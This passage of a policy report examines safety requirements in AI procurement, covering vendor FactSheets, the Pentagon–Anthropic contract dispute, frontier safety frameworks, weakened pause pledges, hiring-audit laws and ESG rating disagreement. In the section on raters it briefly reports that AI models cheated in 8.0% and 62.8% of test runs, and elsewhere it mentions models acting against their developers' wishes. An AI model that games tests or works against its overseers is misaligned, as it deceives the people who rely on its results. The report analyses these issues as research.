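Most American cities have much less bargaining power, and the GovAI Coalition exists partly to pool it. Hundreds of public agencies have joined since San José started the group in 2023. Besides the AI FactSheet, the coalition offers a standard vendor agreement that members can attach to a contract, with terms on areas such as performance, bias and the vendor's use of city data. A vendor that wants to sell to many cities can prepare one set of answers, much as companies once did for CDP's investors. But each city still decides whether to use the templates and whether to reject a vendor over a bad answer.

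The European Commission supports a similar project, in which a group of public buyers and experts wrote model contract clauses for AI. The group based the clauses on terms that Amsterdam developed, and updated them in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The fuller version is for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets a public benefit, and a lighter version is for other systems. Under the fuller version, the supplier promises to run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach agreed levels of accuracy and cybersecurity.

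The European clauses require more of a supplier's risk management than the American templates do, and a buyer can enforce them as contract terms. But buyers don't have to use them, and those who do must add their own terms on matters such as payment and liability. The clauses cover a particular system in its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and were not written to control what the underlying model does for anyone else.

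### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented fight over safety terms in an AI contract began because the buyer wanted fewer of them. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the events, most of which neither side disputes.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed defence users to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. At the time, the Pentagon did not regard either limit as a security risk.

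In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree.

If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

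Anthropic refused, and gave a different reason for each of its two limits. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also believed existing law did not anticipate how much AI could learn about Americans from large collections of data, so a use could be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive stressed that the company had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026).

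The Pentagon's main argument was that a vendor should not decide how the military uses AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also raised a practical concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

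A commander has good reason to dislike a supplier whose approval might be needed for a lawful order during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

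On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that relied on them up to six months. Hegseth also told all companies that do business with the military to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon sent the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had just described the company as "hostile" in a memo, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new draft contract.

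Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures and then, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

Lin also rejected the Pentagon's technical argument that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

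The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the decision and held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

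On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court appears not to have decided on the request.

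If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't enforce the wider boycott. Neither ruling limits a buyer's ordinary freedom to choose another vendor. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, but objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice. A government buyer could apparently still make "all lawful uses" a condition of bidding, and a vendor with stricter limits would lose the bid.

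That loss can be large. Anthropic told the court that if the measures returned, its revenue from defence-related customers would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government did not rebut this. Some contractors may drop Anthropic even where nobody requires it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what else might count as a supply chain risk.

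The case is a poor guide to ordinary purchases. It involved a military buyer and open political hostility, and the government kept discussing joint work on a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, while fighting the company in court. The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before using it, so it did not object to safety in general. It wanted a reliable product but did not want the seller to restrict its use. A hospital or a bank might feel the same about some restrictions. Vendors that limit the use of their models to protect outsiders can therefore expect little gratitude from the customers those limits inconvenience.

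### What companies ask for

Private buyers seldom publish their terms, so there is less evidence about what they ask for. Many start with the questionnaires they already use to check a supplier's computer security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, added an AI version of its standard questionnaire in 2025, based on a list of 243 controls. American universities share a questionnaire called HECVAT, which now includes questions about AI. Buyers typically ask whether the vendor will train models on their data, who can read what their staff type, and how the vendor tests for errors. The vendor usually supplies all the answers itself.

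Some buyers also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. To get one, a company must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and consider how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why. An outside auditor checks that the company has these processes and follows them, returns each year, and repeats the full audit after three years.

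The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer needs to check that it includes the product they are considering. Even if it does, the standard, like ISO 14001, covers procedures and not results, so a certified vendor could just as easily sell an assistant that gives wrong answers 10% of the time as one that gives them 1% of the time.

Microsoft asks some suppliers for the certificate, depending on how sensitive their use of AI is. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all had certificates for at least some of their AI services by the end of 2025, so the certificate does little to distinguish the biggest suppliers from one another. It may be more informative about a small vendor that has never had a formal process. GSA seemed wary of such standards in its March draft, which would have required vendors to disclose whether they had modified a system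 to comply with a commercial or foreign framework.

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying how a product behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. To earn the certificate, a vendor must have its agent tested at least every quarter for problems such as leaked data, harmful output and unauthorised actions. The standard also covers misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, which private buyers' requirements rarely do. So far, few vendors hold the certificate compared with ISO/IEC 42001.

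Insurers could turn such tests into a condition of doing business, because many companies need liability cover before a customer will sign. Many insurers have started by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. A vendor whose insurer adopts them has to bear the risk itself or buy special cover.

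Insurers that offer special cover for AI usually examine the model first. Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, reviews how a model was tested. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses a model before it offers a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. In one of Armilla's examples, a chatbot answers correctly 95% of the time when the policy begins, and the insurer may pay if that falls to 85%. Insurers have a reason to measure accurately because their own money is at stake. But they measure only what they might have to pay for, which leaves out disasters that no court would trace to their customers.

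It is hard to tell whether any of these requirements decides a purchase. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024 and found that they most often chose generative AI tools for their return on investment (30%) or their fit with the buyer's industry (26%). Data privacy problems contributed to 21% of failed pilots, and invented answers to 15%. A two-year-old survey by an investor is weak evidence, but it suggests that failures customers see while trying a product can lose the vendor a sale.

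The UK government's 2024 study of companies that check AI systems counted 524 of them in the country. It also found that many potential customers understood too little about AI's risks to know why they would want a check. There is still little independent evidence of how often buyers reject a vendor over a missing certificate or a bad answer. Johnson and colleagues' interviews suggest that most AI reaches American cities without a standard solicitation, so a vendor's answer to a safety question may never decide the purchase.

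### Few buyers ask about harm to outsiders

A safety claim can be about the product's behaviour in the buyer's own use, the developer's management of risk, or severe harm to people outside the contract. The requirements divide very unevenly among these:

| Who asks | Product behaviour | Developer's risk management | Severe harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Data protection, accuracy, weaker guardrails | Checks on subcontractors | Only if an agency decides to test for it |
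| OMB's 2025 purchasing memo | Testing and monitoring | Some documentation | No |
| OMB and Pentagon neutrality rules | Truthfulness and neutrality | Some documentation | No |
| California's order | Bias and civil rights | An account of safeguards | Partly, through illegal content |
| EU clauses for high-risk systems | Accuracy, oversight, security | Yes | Only from the system the buyer uses |
| GovAI Coalition templates | Performance, bias, data | Some questions | No |
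| Security questionnaires | Data protection and errors | Yes | Rarely |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Yes | The company must consider it but chooses its response |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including weapons and cyberattacks |
| Insurers | Errors that lead to claims | Often | Only where the customer could be liable |
| Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms | No | No | Asked the vendor to remove limits |

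Buyers and insurers mostly ask about the failures they would have to pay for. National governments have more reason to ask about severe harm to third parties. The US General Services Administration has reserved a right to test AI systems that is broad enough to cover such harm, but federal purchasing rules deal more with ideology. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have instead addressed severe risks through laws that apply to developers regardless of who their customers are.

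AIUC-1 is only a limited exception, because a vendor certifies a particular agent, not the model it runs on. Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent refuses every request about dangerous pathogens. The refusal may come from a filter the vendor added, or from instructions that confine the agent to questions about orders and refunds. Another company could build a product on the same model without either safeguard, and the agent's certificate would be poor evidence of how that product would respond.

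## What do AI vendors' safety claims contain?

Vendors tell buyers what their products are for but say very little about how well they work. Of 39 AI FactSheets for products sold to American local governments, 21 contained no performance results. The biggest AI developers publish long policies on severe risks, but they hedge the promises that would be most burdensome to keep, and several have weakened a promise to pause development. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software, yet researchers found audits from only 18 of 391 employers and could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

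A buyer who gets a poor answer from a vendor needs to know why. A stricter requirement can make the vendor disclose a result it is withholding, but the vendor can't report a result if no one has developed the test.

### FactSheets without results

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 AI FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public agencies.

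Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, where 16 of the 39 earned a 3. On training data, 22 earned a 1. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Ten more earned a 2, typically for naming a type of data, such as old permit applications, without identifying the places or people it came from. A small town could not tell from such an answer whether the training data included applications like its own.

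Of the 21 vendors that reported no performance results, 18 named a metric but gave no number. Some vendors mentioned word error rate, a standard measure for transcription software. It is the number of words the software drops, adds or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. A vendor that can name this measure could also report it, so immature science is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

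Even the vendors that gave numbers seldom gave enough detail to interpret them. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose its test had 90 easy questions and ten hard ones, and the product got every easy question right and every hard one wrong. It would score 90%, but fail most of the time in a city where residents mostly ask hard questions. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products either. One vendor's figures covered the time its product saved on writing reports, but not the accuracy of those reports.

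Vendors that want to join the coalition must first complete a FactSheet. But the coalition's reviewers mainly check that the form is complete, not that the answers are accurate or technically sound. A vendor can therefore meet the requirement with answers that contain almost no information, much as chemical companies could belong to Responsible Care without cleaning up their factories.

### Why vendors leave the numbers out

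Because the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, many vendors treat the form as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist in a small city reported not caring how a product worked, only whether it solved the problem.

Vendors also worry about disclosure, because they expect anything they send to a public agency to become available under freedom of information laws, including to their competitors. One vendor called its methods "our edge". Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep quiet about how a product works, but a weaker reason to withhold its error rate, which would do little to help a rival copy it. Vendors may also want to hide a bad error rate because it could put off customers or help someone sue.

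Vendors that build on another company's model often cannot find out what data it was trained on, but they can still test the finished product. Their lack of access therefore explains missing information about training data much better than missing information about performance.

Kuehnert and colleagues still see the FactSheet as a useful way to start a conversation between buyer and vendor. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to treat the form as a "gotcha", and the two sides then worked on improving the system. Vague answers can also help an official decide what to ask next. If a vendor writes that human reviewers prevent bias, the official can ask who they are and what they check. But the researchers advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone, and recommend adding pilots, independent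 audits and ways for governments to share their experience of vendors.

This defence works for a city that has time to ask follow-up questions and buys enough to make a vendor answer them. The researchers volunteered with the coalition and interviewed people already involved in it, so they probably saw the best of these conversations. Many purchases probably involve no such conversation, because cities seem to acquire most of their AI without a standard solicitation.

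### What developers promise about severe risks

FactSheets mostly cover how a product behaves for its buyer. The main public evidence on severe harm to outsiders is the safety frameworks that AI developers began to publish around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI, a French non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six other companies had promised a framework but had not published one.

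The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0%, if the company did not mention the subject, to 100% on each criterion. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

A company that copied the best answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, which is higher than the top score because different companies did best on different criteria. This suggests that developers could promise much more than they do, since at least one competitor has already made each promise counted in that score.

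Frameworks lost many points for discretionary wording, such as "may consider" instead of "will". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judged the risks "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group to review risks, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Several companies promise stronger safeguards if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone planning serious harm, but do not define "meaningful". No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help succeed less than 1% of the time.

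Some vagueness is reasonable because developers are planning for models that do not exist yet. But vague wording also has a legal advantage. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a developer can break a promise that "we will test every three months" but not a statement that "we may test." This gives developers a reason to promise less, just as penalties for greenwashing can lead companies to say less about their environmental record.

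Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored commitments, not practice, so a careful company with a short framework could score worse than a careless one with a long framework. They note, for example, that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. They also gave credit for having a safeguard without judging whether it would work. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

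Buyers should be especially cautious about using these scores to compare companies. A company outside the five that the researchers considered the leaders in AI capability got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because ambitious promises are easy to make when a company's models are nowhere near the danger threshold. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third.

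### The retreat from promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model is potentially the most expensive one in a safety framework. Anthropic was the first to make it, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

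According to Anthropic (2026), the policy pushed it to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the stricter level of safeguards into use in May 2025. But that month it also narrowed that level's security standard, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that biological risk was more likely to come from ordinary users getting around its safeguards than from theft.

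The 2025 policy also had an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. It gave three reasons:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
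- American politics had turned against regulation, so the government was unlikely to make other developers take the same precautions.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, added that this situation had not yet arisen.

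Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This means roughly a model that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, when the commercial pressure to continue would probably be strongest. The company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations.

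In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review it and publish their disagreements. Buyers can learn more about the risks than before, but they have less assurance about what Anthropic will do about them.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for the changes they traced at two other developers, though the companies' internal practices may not have changed.

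| Developer and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pausing | Pause if safeguards fall behind, with an exception from 2025 for competitors' conduct | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Google DeepMind: releasing a model | No comparison with competitors | May justify a release by how little it adds to the risk from competitors' models |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | A threshold with an example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | "Substantially accelerating", with no figure |
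| xAI: testing of safeguards by outsiders | A commitment | No commitment |
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a threat | "Immediately" | "May notify" |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) adds OpenAI and Meta to the companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta's framework applies its strictest limit only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the limit could stop applying to Meta's model if a competitor released an equally dangerous one.

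The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends such comparisons, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. That is true, but comparisons can let standards fall over time. If two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 5% more risk than the other's last release, the risk will be 63% higher after ten releases, even though neither developer will ever have taken much more risk than its competitor.

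Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and some now regard all such commitments as worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, since Anthropic says the original promise led to real safeguards while they were practical. But a buyer can't rely for long on a promise that the vendor can rewrite. A customer who asked only whether Anthropic had a published safety framework would have been told yes both before and after February 2026, so a requirement can become hollow while every supplier still meets it.

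### When silence could mean anything

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. They must have an independent auditor check the tool each year for differences by race and sex, post the results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the tool. Most employers lease these tools, so the law makes the buyer responsible for publishing evidence about a vendor's product.

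Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these audits as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so those figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke it. The law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can be used to overrule a human judgement. Suppose two banks use the same software to score applicants, and both give the score a weight of 40%. The first gives the interview and references 30% each, so it must publish an audit. The second gives the interview 45% and references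 15%, so it does not have to. Applicants see the same software at both banks and have no way to learn the weights.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit, including that the employer does not use such a tool, has decided that the law does not cover it, is waiting for an auditor, or has commissioned an audit and kept it private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letter, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York, so the law may have changed some employers' behavior without producing any audits.

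The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. It also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. Applicants may have struggled to complain, since only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

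Published audits have weaknesses too. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every one they could find by November 2024, 116 in all. The audits compare groups using an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

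Missing information can hide a low ratio. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 400 identify themselves as men, 400 as women, and 200 do not answer. The employer advances 200 of the men and 170 of the women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.85. If the other 200 are 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of those men and 30 of those women advance, the true rates are 52% for men and 40% for women, and the ratio falls to 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make the difference between passing and failing in this way.

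The audits can also measure the wrong thing. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could pass this comparison even if nearly all the people it interviewed were men.

### Bad faith or immature measurement?

These failures call for different remedies:

| Finding | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
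| FactSheets with no performance results | Non-disclosure |
| Accuracy figures from tests the vendor does not describe | Means–ends gap: the vendor answers, but the buyer still cannot choose well |
| Developers that promised a framework and published none | Policy–practice gap |
| Frameworks without measurable limits | Means–ends gap: a company could follow the framework and still take too much risk |
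| Weakened promises to pause | Neither gap: the company changed the policy instead of breaking it |
| Employers with no audit on their websites | Unknown |
| Hiring audits with missing data or unsuitable measures | Means–ends gap |
| New York City's enforcement | Policy–practice gap: the city passed a law and barely enforced it |

A vendor or employer acts in bad faith if it hides a result it has a duty to publish, or makes a promise it does not intend to keep. Silence alone does not prove either, because a company hiding a bad result looks the same as one that never measured.

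The best evidence of bad faith comes from New York. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, although the employer may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits they collected were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Employers seem to have withheld the bad results. Publishing a low ratio could help an applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 a day for each violation, and the city did little to look for violations.

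xAI's record is suspicious but less conclusive. Its draft framework contained specific danger thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capability, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. The company may have removed them to avoid the consequences, or may have decided that they were badly chosen. Without an explanation from xAI, outsiders can't tell.

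Vendors had no duty to report results, so the FactSheets are not evidence of bad faith, and Kuehnert and colleagues explicitly decline to infer the vendors' motives. But immature measurement does not explain most of the missing performance figures. Vendors had a commercial reason to disclose little, and the coalition accepted forms without much detail.

Stelling and colleagues' scores for the safety frameworks help separate what developers are unwilling to do from what they are unable to do. The median score on governance, such as risk committees and internal audits, was 20%, but a company that copied every competitor's best practice would have reached 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. Banks have used such arrangements for decades, so developers could adopt them without any new science. On analysing risk and deciding how much to accept, the combined best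 practices reached only 39%, and no developer stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. Plans for controlling a model that acts against its developer's wishes had a median score of 6%, and researchers do not yet know how to do this reliably.

Measurement of biological risk is still immature. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Better tests would therefore address one of Anthropic's reasons for abandoning its promise to pause, but they would not change its competitors' behaviour or the politics of regulation.

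## Do raters agree on which companies are responsible, and does it matter?

Agencies that score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance often disagree about which ones are doing well. The scores of six large agencies had an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement, while credit ratings correlate at about 0.99. Two recent indexes of AI developers rank companies more similarly, but they have only eight companies in common and rely on many of the same documents.

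The disagreement matters when a buyer cannot judge a vendor's FactSheet or safety framework and wants to rely on someone else's score, because the choice of rater can then determine which vendors pass. Even when raters agree about a company, the buyer may learn little about its products. In one set of tests, one Google model cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 62.8%.

### Six opinions of the same company

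*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2020) compared the 2014 ratings that six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Vigeo Eiris, RobecoSAM, Asset4 and MSCI) gave the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The average correlation for governance alone was 0.30.

Two raters whose scores correlate at 0.54 will agree about 68% of the time on which of two randomly chosen companies is more responsible, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. They would agree 50% of the time by guessing, and about 95% of the time if their scores correlated at 0.99.

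Each of the six agencies placed 184 companies in its top 20%, and only 15 companies were in all six top groups. The agencies were not scoring at random, since random scores would almost never put even one company in all six. But an investor who relied on a single agency would have picked many companies that another agency did not place in its top 20%.

Credit raters have an easier job. They all estimate a borrower's chance of default, and they work from accounts that follow mature rules. Nobody can observe a company's true ESG performance, and in 2014 companies had wide discretion over what to report. The 0.99 is also only a rough benchmark, which Berg and colleagues calculated by converting the letter grades in a 1998 study to numbers.

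### Where the disagreement comes from

Raters can disagree about what to count, how to measure it and how much each part should matter. Berg and colleagues call these disagreements scope, measurement and weights divergence. Before they could separate the three, they had to make six very different rating systems comparable. Vigeo Eiris supplied 38 indicators and Asset4 supplied 282, and few indicators matched exactly.

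They sorted all 709 indicators into 65 categories, such as water, labour practices and lobbying, and created a category whenever at least two agencies had indicators for the same subject. They then averaged each agency's indicators within a category, so that every company had a score from each agency for water, another for labour practices, and so on. Finally, they used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave to each category:

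rating = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + error

C₁ is the company's score in the first category and w₁ is that category's weight. Weights could not be negative, since a better score should never lower the overall rating. This sum accounted for between 79% and 99% of the variation in each agency's ratings. The 99%, for KLD, is less impressive because KLD published no overall rating, and Berg and colleagues had made one themselves by subtracting the number of weaknesses from the number of strengths.

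With categories and weights in hand, they could divide the disagreement among its causes. An invented case with two raters and three categories shows the idea. Both raters score the same manufacturer out of 100:

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 80 | 50% | 60 | 30% |
| Labour practices | 60 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
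| Lobbying | Not rated | None | 10 | 20% |
| **Overall** | **70** | | **45** | |

Changing one part of Rater A's method at a time shows where the 25-point gap between its rating of 70 and Rater B's 45 comes from. If A used B's scores for energy and labour but kept its own equal weights, its rating would fall to 55, so measurement accounts for 15 points. Perhaps A asked whether the company had an energy-saving policy, while B looked at how much electricity it used. If A then also counted lobbying, at 20% of the total, its rating would fall to 46, so scope accounts for 9 points. Replacing A's equal weights for energy and labour with B's unequal ones removes the last point.

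A buyer that required a score of at least 60 would accept this manufacturer on A's rating and reject it on B's.

The divergence between real ratings splits in roughly the same proportions. In a later version of the study, Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of it to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weights. The small share for weights is surprising because the agencies had very different priorities. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Vigeo Eiris gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

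The line between measurement and scope depends on how broad the categories are. One agency may judge gender equality by the share of women on the board and another by the pay gap. Berg and colleagues put both in the same category and count the difference as measurement, but they could reasonably have treated them as separate subjects. If they had matched only identical indicators, scope would have explained all of the disagreement. They got nearly the same results when they sorted the indicators into 26 categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, but those categories are even broader. The finding that weights matter little looks more reliable than the exact split between measurement and scope.

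Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which a company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with the same agency in the others. An analyst who admires a company's climate policy may be more generous about its labour record. Agencies may add to the effect by usually having each analyst assess whole companies instead of one category across many companies.

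### More disclosure, more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. They studied ratings of 5,637 companies by MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics between 2004 and 2016. When a country or stock exchange made ESG disclosure compulsory, disagreement about the companies there rose relative to companies elsewhere, which makes it more likely that disclosure was the cause.

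Their explanation is that raters all treat silence the same way. If a company in a dangerous industry does not publish its injury rate, every rater will probably mark it down. If it then publishes a rate of three injuries per million hours worked, one rater may compare that with an industry average of five and be impressed, while another may notice that the rate was two the year before. So some of the earlier agreement was very weak evidence of how safe the company was, because the raters had only been making the same guess.

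In the version they published in 2022, Christensen and colleagues added that raters disagree more about outcomes, such as injury rates, than about policies. The categories in *Aggregate Confusion* show a similar pattern:

| Category | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|
| Membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge | 0.92 |
| Environmental policy | 0.55 |
| Energy | 0.38 |
| Water | 0.36 |
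| Health and safety | 0.30 |
| Taxes | 0.04 |

Anyone can look up whether a company has joined the Global Compact, but joining proves little about its conduct. This is a problem for buyers who want a rating that everybody accepts, because the easiest way to make raters agree is to have them check that a policy exists, and a supplier can adopt a policy without doing anything else. Buyers could then trust a rating more because raters agree on it, even though it has become a worse measure of results.

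Disclosure can be useful even when raters disagree about it. Companies' emissions fell after Britain and the United States made them publish the amounts in tonnes, and that didn't depend on agreement about an overall score. A buyer can use the published figures directly, without relying on raters.

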